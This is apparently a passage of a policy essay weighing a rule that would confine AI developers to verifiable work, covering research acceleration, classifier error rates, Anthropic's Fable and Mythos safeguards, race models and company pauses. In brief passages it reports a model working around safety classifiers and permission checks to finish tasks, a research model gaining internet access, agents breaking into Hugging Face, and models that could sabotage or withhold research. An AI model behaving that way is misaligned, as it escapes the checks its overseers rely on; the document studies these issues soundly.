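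The restriction would permit much of this first step, since other researchers can repeat experiments and test programs. It would forbid the second step, in which AI does the conceptual research, until someone had shown that the new methods for judging such research worked. That order is sensible and close to what Carlsmith recommends. But he also wants developers to try to automate conceptual research, and a fixed list of forbidden tasks could still stop them once the methods were ready.

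The methods may also fall short. Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance could enable an average crowdworker to judge new research in string theory, and safety researchers may one day be in a similar position. A model with hostile aims could also sabotage its work in ways that are hard to detect, or hold back good ideas. Even checks that catch bad results can't reveal good ones the model withheld. Carlsmith also worries that researchers will run out of time even if everything else goes well.

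### Whether slower research would buy time

Greenblatt would also much rather have more time than hand safety work to AI in a hurry. Supporters of the restriction can reply that it would provide some of that time by slowing the research that makes AI more powerful.

AI is already speeding up that research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully examine the reasoning.

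Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. If the doubling comes entirely from algorithms, Cotra estimates that they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and multiplying either by four doubles the rate at which algorithms improve.

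Combining this model with TasteVal gives a rough estimate of how much the restriction would slow progress. Suppose algorithms now improve three times as fast as they used to. For the overall pace to have doubled, algorithms must have supplied half of the earlier progress, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Suppose also that TasteVal's figure of 2.3 applies at Anthropic, and that the restriction removes this advantage but doesn't affect AI coding. The rate of improvement in algorithms then falls by a factor of √2.3, or about 1.5, from three times the old rate to twice the old rate. Overall progress falls from twice the old pace to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 times, so progress that now takes a year would take 16 months.

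That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. TasteVal's confidence interval alone allows anything from 1.2 to 1.9 times the old pace. But the estimate suggests that AI research would still move faster under a rule that permits coding than it did before AI began to help.

Whether four extra months would make people safer depends on how much AI contributes to conceptual safety work. Suppose AI lets researchers do y times as much of this work in a year. Without the restriction, capabilities advance at twice the old pace, so researchers complete y / 2 units of conceptual work for each unit of progress in capabilities. With the restriction, capabilities advance at 1.5 times the old pace and conceptual work continues at its old rate, so researchers complete 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, units. The restriction therefore helps if y is below about 1.33 and hurts if it is above.

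On Greenblatt's evidence, y was probably close to 1 for the models he used, and it could have been below 1 if researchers lost time to work that looked better than it was. The restriction would then have given safety researchers a modest advantage. A model that could do conceptual research as well as current ones write code would push y far above 1.33, and the same restriction would put safety research further behind.

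This reply works only if rivals slow down too. If one developer adopted the restriction alone, its competitors would soon have the most capable models, which would still be improving at twice the old pace. The restricted developer's safety researchers would gain no time and would lose whatever help AI could have given them. On the estimate above, a developer with a three-month lead would lose all of it within a year.

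## Telling permitted requests from forbidden ones

A developer adopting the restriction would have to apply it to millions of requests a day, most of which no employee would read. A rule in its usage policy would not be enough, because some of Anthropic's paying customers already break its policy or terms. The developer would also need software to sort requests, a way to handle forbidden ones, and a way to recognise customers with special permission. Anthropic built all of this in 2026 to stop its strongest models from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

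### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, but only individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival product. When a classifier flags something, a weaker Claude Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the user never opened can trigger the switch.

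In the cybersecurity screening described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a small detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a second AI trained to judge such requests. The system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block the request. This is inexpensive while the second AI handles only a small share of requests, but under the restriction it might have to judge half of them.

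The biology classifier learns from a written set of rules. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules with expert advice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new rules cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent. Fable can now explain a patient's lab results, but it still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

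Some of the remaining mistakes are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless. As a result, someone who narrowly gets past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material.

Security professionals whose work Fable blocks can apply for access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Both individuals and organisations can get permission for defensive work, such as analysing malware, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Only organisations can get permission to attack systems as a test. That permission covers up to 75 people, and a decision takes two weeks or more. A third tier, for testing systems such as power grids, covers up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. An outside firm, Persona, checks individual applicants'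 photo ID and may ask them to take a selfie.

Checks like these work only for facts the developer has prepared to verify. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone, and Fable did not return until 1 July.

### Why that case is easier

Few customers need what Fable blocks. Its classifiers fired in fewer than 5 percent of sessions at launch, including false alarms. A quick-check rule would remove about 47 percent of Claude conversations, and a professional-judgement rule about 18 percent, by the middle estimates given earlier.

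The safeguards also reduced the model's measured ability only slightly. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. But Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

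Strategic questions are harder to filter than requests for help with a computer exploit, which usually contain recognisable technical material. A strategic question can come up during almost any task, as when someone fixing a sales spreadsheet asks whether to drop the cheapest product. Refusing borderline requests about virology inconveniences a few thousand specialists, but doing the same for strategy would block help with budgets, job adverts and much of the email that managers write.

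Anthropic can often base its rules on something the classifier can detect. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. But whether a task is verifiable depends partly on what happens after the model answers. A request to draft a lease looks the same to the classifier whether a lawyer will review the draft or the tenant will sign it that afternoon.

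Vetting users would also achieve less than it does for Mythos. It works there because the main danger is a malicious user, and an honest biologist will probably use an answer about a virus honestly. The restriction to verifiable work guards against faults in the answer itself, and a lawyer's honesty doesn't protect her from being misled by those. A developer could approve people for their ability to check answers, for example by letting tax specialists ask for tax advice. But no qualification shows that someone can recognise a good answer when experts dispute what a good answer is.

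The restriction is in one respect easier to enforce than a ban on helping people make biological weapons. A single answer that gets past such a ban could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas a single piece of unchecked legal advice rarely does much harm. A developer enforcing the restriction could therefore let more forbidden requests through to refuse fewer permitted ones.

### How many mistakes a classifier would make

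Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and the rule forbids a tenth of them. Its classifier blocks 95 percent of forbidden requests and 2 percent of permitted ones (all these figures are invented). Each day, the service lets through 500,000 of the 10 million forbidden requests and refuses 1.8 million of the 90 million permitted ones.

For a given classifier, the balance between the two kinds of mistake depends on how much the rule forbids. For the last two rows, we used the earlier estimates for the professional-judgement and quick-check rules, assuming that requests divide the same way as conversations.

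| Share of requests forbidden | Forbidden requests that get through | Permitted requests refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 1.98 million | 68% |
| 10% | 500,000 | 1.8 million | 16% |
| 18% | 900,000 | 1.64 million | 9% |
| 47% | 2.35 million | 1.06 million | 2% |

When forbidden requests are rare, most refusals are mistakes, which is roughly what Fable's biology users complained about. A broad rule makes forbidden requests common, so most refusals are correct, but millions of forbidden requests get through every day.

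With a 2 percent error rate and independent mistakes, a session of 20 permitted requests has a 33 percent chance of at least one wrongful block, and an agent's task of 200 requests has a 98 percent chance. Claude's programming interface doesn't switch to a weaker model unless the customer sets that up, so a block there can stop the whole job.

Anthropic's published figures can replace some of the hypothetical ones. Fable 5's classifiers fired in less than 5 percent of sessions, so they fired wrongly in less than 5 percent. If a session averages 20 requests and the mistakes are independent, the error rate per request is below 0.26 percent. At that rate, the hypothetical service would refuse at most about 230,000 permitted requests a day.

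The System Card reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity requests. An earlier update blocked one reported way around the safeguards in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless programming. A catch rate of 99 percent would let through 100,000 forbidden requests a day. Both results also come from examples Anthropic had already collected, and customers will ask for things it did not think of.

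The low rate of wrongful blocks probably would not carry over to the restriction. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, put 120 academic exam questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 32 of the 45 questions on school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, including all 15 on biology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Anthropic has since retuned the classifier, so these rates are out of date, but they suggest that mistakes cluster in subjects close to the forbidden ones.

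Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 20 percent of permitted requests near that edge and none elsewhere. If a tenth of permitted requests are near the edge, it wrongly blocks 2 percent of all permitted requests, as in the example. If half are near the edge, because ordinary office work involves business judgement, the rate rises to 10 percent and the service refuses 9 million permitted requests a day.

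A fall in refusals can also mean that the rule has changed. Anthropic reports about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code for Fable 5.1. Part of the fall came from better sorting of requests, and part from a decision to let the model look for flaws in source code. An outsider who saw only the percentage could not tell how much each contributed.

The model itself can interfere with enforcement. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish its task. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. At that upper limit, a service producing 100 million outputs a day would have 10,000 such cases daily.

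### Work that fits both descriptions

Even a perfect classifier would need a rule for tasks that are partly verifiable. In an invented example, a retailer asks for a spreadsheet to rank towns for a new shop. Oakford scores 8 out of 10 for passing trade and 4 for cheap rent, and Milbury scores 5 and 8. If passing trade counts for 70 percent of the total, Oakford wins by 6.8 to 5.9. If it counts for 40 percent, Milbury wins by 6.8 to 5.6. Anyone can check the arithmetic in a minute, but the choice of town depends on the weights, which nobody can check until the shop has traded for a year or two.

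The AI delivers the same kind of file whether it or the retailer supplies the weights, but if the AI supplies them, it is setting strategy rather than doing arithmetic. A workable rule might permit the spreadsheet but require the user to enter every assumption that affects the ranking. Many users would then ask the AI what to enter, and the classifier would have to catch that request instead.

Code that scores job applicants raises a similar problem with larger consequences. Tests can confirm that a program adds five points for a degree and subtracts two for a gap in employment, but not that people with such gaps do worse in the job. If the AI chose those criteria, it has made a management decision and delivered it as tested code. The firm can then run the program on 100,000 applicants without sending the AI developer another request, so a classifier can prevent those decisions only by blocking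 the original request for the code.

As with the AI interviewers, a firm that hires in bulk could later check whether the scores predict good work, and a developer might permit the program for such firms after a trial period.

The third case looks the most like verifiable work. A company asks the AI to rewrite a supply contract as a formal specification, so that a program can confirm that no two clauses conflict and that every late delivery leads to a defined penalty. The original requires the supplier to make "reasonable efforts" to deliver on time, which the AI translates as three attempts within ten days. The program accepts the specification because it is consistent, but a court might expect more or less of the supplier. The translation of 26 mathematics textbooks described earlier went wrong in the same way, even though mathematical language is far more exact than the language of contracts.

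A developer could permit the consistency check and forbid the translation, so that a lawyer has to write the specification. That would be safe, but the translation is most of the labour the company wanted to save.

### Declaring a field verifiable

A developer can add a task to the permitted list without changing the rule, by announcing a new way to check that task. Suppose it pays litigators to write a rubric, a list of points that a good strategy memo should cover, and has an AI mark memos against it. Each memo then gets a score within a minute, and the developer can describe litigation strategy as verifiable.

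The description is fair only if the AI grader agrees with experts, and on judgement-heavy work agreement is poor. In the 2026 TASTE study of AI safety proposals, the best model picked the proposal that researchers preferred 60 percent of the time, while other researchers did so 77 percent of the time. Suppose 20 memos in 100 have a serious flaw. A grader that judged 60 percent of both sound and flawed memos correctly would pass 48 sound memos and 8 flawed ones, so 14 percent of those it passed would be flawed. It would also reject 32 sound memos. At 77 percent accuracy, about 7 percent of the passed memos would still be flawed.

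Another weakness of rubrics is that two pieces of work can meet the same number of criteria and differ greatly in quality. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports two scores for each model on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score almost the same by rubric, at 61.8 and 61.2 percent, but Opus leads by 1800 to 1611 in Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means Opus would win about three comparisons in four. Head-to-head judges can be wrong too, and may reward polish, but the two methods can't both be a reliable check on the same work.

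Developers already use AI graders when a program can't do the whole check. In ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack that reads a secret. A program can confirm that the secret is correct, but it can't easily tell whether the model used the intended flaw, so an AI judge decides. In the results for Mythos 5.1, each model judged its own attacks. The judging method had been compared with expert audits of attacks, which is some reassurance. Anthropic also used a language model to grade the real traffic on which it measured how often Fable blocks searches for security flaws, so the grader's mistakes can affect the classifiers' published error rates.

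A regulator could require a developer to test its grader on memos marked by independent experts, and to publish how often those experts agree. If the experts are split on a question, as the TASTE researchers were before they discussed the proposals, a grader can't be reliable on that question, even if it closely matches one expert's marks.

### When approval becomes a formality

A developer could also permit hard-to-check work whenever a person commits to reviewing it. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme has a version of this for firms that serve clients. The firm's staff run the model, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The firm has to explain how its service runs and name the company officer who signs off, but the listed requirements do not include evidence that the reviewers catch mistakes.

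Reviewers miss a lot even without AI. The attorneys who check default judgments in Los Angeles spend less than 20 seconds on each requirement, and about one in seven of the audited judgments was faulty. The law students who used an AI assistant still missed some of its wrong verdicts, even though they were in a research trial and could look up the passage behind each verdict. A manager reviewing a strategy memo has no such passage to look up and usually has other work to do.

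The court rulings on fake citations show that lawyers sometimes sign invented material, but not how often reviewers miss it, because nobody has counted the fakes that lawyers caught before filing. In strategy and management, nobody has counted even the failures, because a reviewer who wrongly approves a plan may never learn it was a mistake.

Proper review would also take a lot of labour. Spending ten minutes on each of the 10 million forbidden requests in the example would take about 208,000 people working eight-hour days, and spending 20 seconds on each would take about 7,000. Customers would supply this labour, so they would save money by reviewing faster, and the developer would see the same approval either way.

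Approval rates don't show which reviewers are paying attention. If 2 percent of memos are seriously flawed, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 98 percent of the time. A firm could test reviewers by planting memos with known errors. With 20 planted memos, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors would find about 18, and one who catches 60 percent would find about 12. The planted errors would have to be ones that experts agree on, such as a missed deadline or a misquoted clause, so the test wouldn't show whether a reviewer can recognize a bad strategy.

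## Whether one developer could hold the restriction alone

Even a developer that sorted requests perfectly would have to keep refusing the forbidden ones while its rivals accepted them. Its customers could immediately take those requests to a rival, and the developer would still face whatever danger its rivals' unchecked work created.

### Two developers and one choice

Suppose two developers of equal size, A and B, each decide whether to adopt the restriction. The table uses invented payoffs, which combine everything a company cares about, including its profits and its chance of surviving a disaster. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

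| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A does not restrict** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B keeps the restriction, A gets 10 by abandoning it and 8 by keeping it. If B abandons it, A gets 5 by abandoning it and 3 by keeping it. A does better by abandoning the restriction whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both abandon the restriction and get 5 each, when they could have had 8 each by keeping it.

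Now suppose a lone unrestricted developer gets only 7, and the other payoffs stay the same. If B restricts, A prefers 8 to 7 and restricts too, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual abandonment is also stable, because a developer that restricts alone gets 3 instead of 5. The outcome depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will restrict with probability p, A's expected payoff is 8p + 3(1 − p) from restricting and 7p + 5(1 − p) from abandoning the restriction, so restricting is better only if p is above two-thirds.

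The payoff to a lone unrestricted developer is 8 + M − D, where M is the value of the forbidden market it picks up, including customers who leave its rival, and D is its own expected loss from the added danger. M exceeds D by 2 in the first table, and D exceeds M by 1 in the second version. Mutual restraint becomes stable when D exceeds M, so a larger forbidden market makes restraint harder to keep. Greater perceived danger makes it easier, but only if the developer expects to suffer the harm itself.

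In the earlier central estimate, forbidden sales were about 34 billion dollars a year for Anthropic and OpenAI together. If one of them broke a shared restriction, won all of those sales and kept half the money as profit, it would gain 17 billion dollars a year. If its owners valued the company at 1 trillion dollars (an invented figure), that profit would outweigh the expected loss unless breaking the restriction added more than 1.7 percentage points a year to the chance of a disaster that destroyed the company. Someone who thinks unchecked legal advice is mostly a nuisance would estimate the added risk to be far lower.

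We can't tell from public statements which version developers think they are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would back a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. Support for a joint pause fits both versions, because developers prefer 8 to 5 in each. It would be more informative to know whether each developer would carry on if all its rivals had already stopped.

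In Fudenberg and Koh's model, trust plays much the same role as p does here. When firms have little confidence that a rival would ever stop, they race until disaster occurs. When trust is moderate, faster detection can make things worse for a while, because each firm would rather wait to see its rival stop first.

In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers race as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe would be. The payoff table suggests one way this could happen. If A is sure that B will cause the disaster anyway, the loss reduces the payoff of both of A's options equally, so A's choice stays the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma altogether, arguing that people may overestimate the rewards of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

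### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of the trade-off between safety and performance. In it, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

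Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway and now wins with a riskier system. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = µ / (e × n)

with full safety if the result is above 1. More teams or more enmity lower this number. A larger µ raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

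Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

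In every row, the safest case is the one in which teams don't know how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that commits to full safety in advance, but the result can be calculated from their assumptions. Without any commitment, two teams with full enmity that know nothing about capabilities both choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent risk of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 for each team. If one team commits to full safety and its rival believes it, the rival can win without sacrificing as much safety, so it does best by raising its own safety level to about 0.82. The risk of disaster falls to 12 percent. The committed team wins only one race in three, but it always wins safely, so its expected payoff rises to 0.33.

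So one developer can benefit from restraint if its rivals believe in it. If the rival ignores the promise and keeps its safety at 0.5, the committed team wins one race in eight, its payoff falls to 0.125 and the risk of disaster is still 44 percent. A team that had convinced its rival would also be tempted to cheat, since it could raise its payoff to about 0.43 by secretly cutting its safety to 0.7. The promise is therefore worth much less if the developer can quietly withdraw it.

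Rivals have less reason to respond in a more recent model. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. In the main scenario, each lab puts half its computing power into capability research. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the common rule that would serve the three labs best, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent.

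If only one lab slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. Gan calculates that this achieves 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if every lab followed it. Labs also offset part of any safety improvement by moving faster. If every lab had to raise the share of computing power it gives to safety from 5 to 25 percent, all three would race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent.

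Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by other forecasters and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The comparison between one lab and three is more informative than the levels of risk. The model also leaves out income from customers, which is most of what a developer would lose under the restriction, so a lone developer would probably face more pressure than Gan's slow lab.

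Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out how dangerous racing has to be before firms slow down by themselves. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leader gets ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The answer depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race:

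- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and a safe pace are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and racing is not.

With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The middle range resembles the version of the payoff table with 7 in it. For example, at a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down loses it only 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make it race. Above the upper boundary, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

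Secrecy weakens restraint in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Rivals could check a competitor's public AI products for breaches of the restriction, for example by asking for a litigation strategy, but they could not see whether the competitor's own staff used its AI to plan research.

### The commitment Anthropic dropped

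In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to strengthen safeguards as its models became more capable, and to pause development and deployment if a model reached the next capability level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare these terms with the ones that replaced them on 24 February 2026.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
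|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards for much stronger models | Anthropic's own commitments | Mostly recommendations to the whole industry |
| Rivals do less | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic starts from a lower level, and goes further if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Rivals do more | No commitment | Anthropic tries to match more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable |
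| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of non-binding goals |

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival on course to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The May 2025 text also allowed interim measures when the company could not put the required safeguards in place at once.

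Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak evidence that others should act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. One company might also be unable to provide some of the later safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described protecting models from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, the company also argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

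Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but they think Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also argue that if only collective action can work, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

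Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, as does *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company judged in October that it had met one of its non-binding goals, a better way to find holes in its weapons filters, about three months early.

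This history is fairly strong evidence that a costly promise made by one developer alone would not hold. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment before it reached the levels where the harder safeguards would have applied. It kept its existing protections, which it said it had put in place at reasonable cost. The restriction would be expensive from the first day, since the quick-check rule would remove roughly 28 percent of Anthropic's revenue by the earlier estimate.

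The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive measures. A developer under the restriction would have a similar reason to declare a field verifiable, because it could then sell in that market again.

One developer's example can spread when it costs little to follow. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after 2023, and some governments have since made such frameworks compulsory. There is less reason to expect rivals to copy a rule that costs them a quarter of their sales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well even the existing voluntary measures work over the long term.

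### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic has held firm on a narrower refusal. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

A court granted Anthropic an injunction in March. On 27 August the federal judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's designation of the company, ruling that the government had violated its constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that Lin saw no sign of a genuine fear of sabotage, because the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. Axios expected the government to appeal. Anthropic was also fighting a second Pentagon designation, made under a different law, in the federal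 appeals court in Washington, D.C.

The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers during the dispute. Any business Anthropic lost was small compared with its growth, since its total revenue still rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters.

The dispute shows that a developer can refuse a powerful customer for months and survive. But Anthropic refused two uses that most of its customers would never ask for. Many people would find both uses alarming, and Anthropic could explain each refusal in a sentence. A ban on business strategy would affect far more customers and give them much less reason to sympathise.

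The restriction would also cause more conflict with governments. "All lawful purposes" includes forecasting an invasion, planning a campaign and drafting policy, all of which a no-production rule forbids. A developer that refused this work would withhold much of what a defence ministry wants from AI, giving the ministry a stronger reason to use whatever legal powers it has.

### Pauses that lasted days or weeks

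OpenAI twice paused some of its most valuable work in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

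OpenAI had a specific reason for the September pause and could resume training once it had contained its models. It kept selling its existing products, so customers had no immediate reason to leave. Rivals also had little time to exploit either pause, since the two together lasted about 25 days, or 7 percent of a year. The August pause affected only part of the company's training.

Opinion within the industry had also shifted. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that every frontier developer should act as if this had happened to it, and called for slower progress. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described a rare moment of agreement among the major labs. A company that pauses at such a time can expect some credit and less criticism from investors than usual.

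None of these conditions would help a developer maintain a permanent restriction on use. Customers would have no repair to wait for and no date when sales would resume, and rivals would have years to win over those the developer turned away.

Anthropic then went somewhat further, announcing on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause does give up future sales, and Anthropic acted alone. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier and so still had a very strong product to sell. If rivals release something better, each further month of the pause will cost Anthropic more. How long it continues the pause then will be better evidence of whether one developer can hold back alone than the announcement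 is.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but said that limiting the rate of progress needed coordination among companies and some government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable. In October, Anthropic announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

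### Money already committed

Investors and suppliers have paid for far more than verifiable work. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

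Spread evenly over 15 years (a period chosen only for illustration), that would be 200 billion dollars a year, about twice the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The five companies have other income and other uses for the buildings, but they are counting on AI sales to grow a great deal, and the restriction would reduce those sales.

These commitments put pressure on a developer that holds the restriction alone, even if it has signed none of them. If it gives up forbidden work and rents less computing power, the owner of the data centre still has to cover its costs and will look for another tenant, most likely a rival that accepts the forbidden work. One developer's restraint could therefore make its competitors' expansion cheaper. Anthropic would also still owe the minimum payments in its own contracts.

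Anthropic would also have had to explain the restriction to new shareholders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was preparing to go public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. No plausible estimate of the market for code and proofs comes near that figure. Karpf mainly objects that a company winning the race should not decide how the industry regulates itself. That is a fair objection to Amodei's influence over policy, but the leading company is also the one that can best afford to give up some sales.

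### What a lone developer might gain

Restraint can also attract customers and staff. In his November essay, Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading company. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and offers no figures, but the spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits it.

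Customers might also trust a developer more if it sold only work that they could check. The quick-check rule would remove 28 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and permitted sales would have to grow by 39 percent to replace it. That seems far too much to expect from reputation alone. The professional-judgement rule would remove about 8 percent, which 9 percent growth in permitted sales would replace. A fast-growing company might manage that, especially if banks and hospitals valued the assurance.

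Lower liability would help less. Suppose a dollar of forbidden sales costs a developer 40 cents in computing power and leaves 60 cents of profit. The developer would gain by refusing the work only if it expected to pay more than 60 cents in claims per dollar of sales. Many victims could not prove their case, and others would sue the firm that used the AI before they sued the company that made it. Courts would have to become much stricter with developers before liability alone made the restriction worth adopting.

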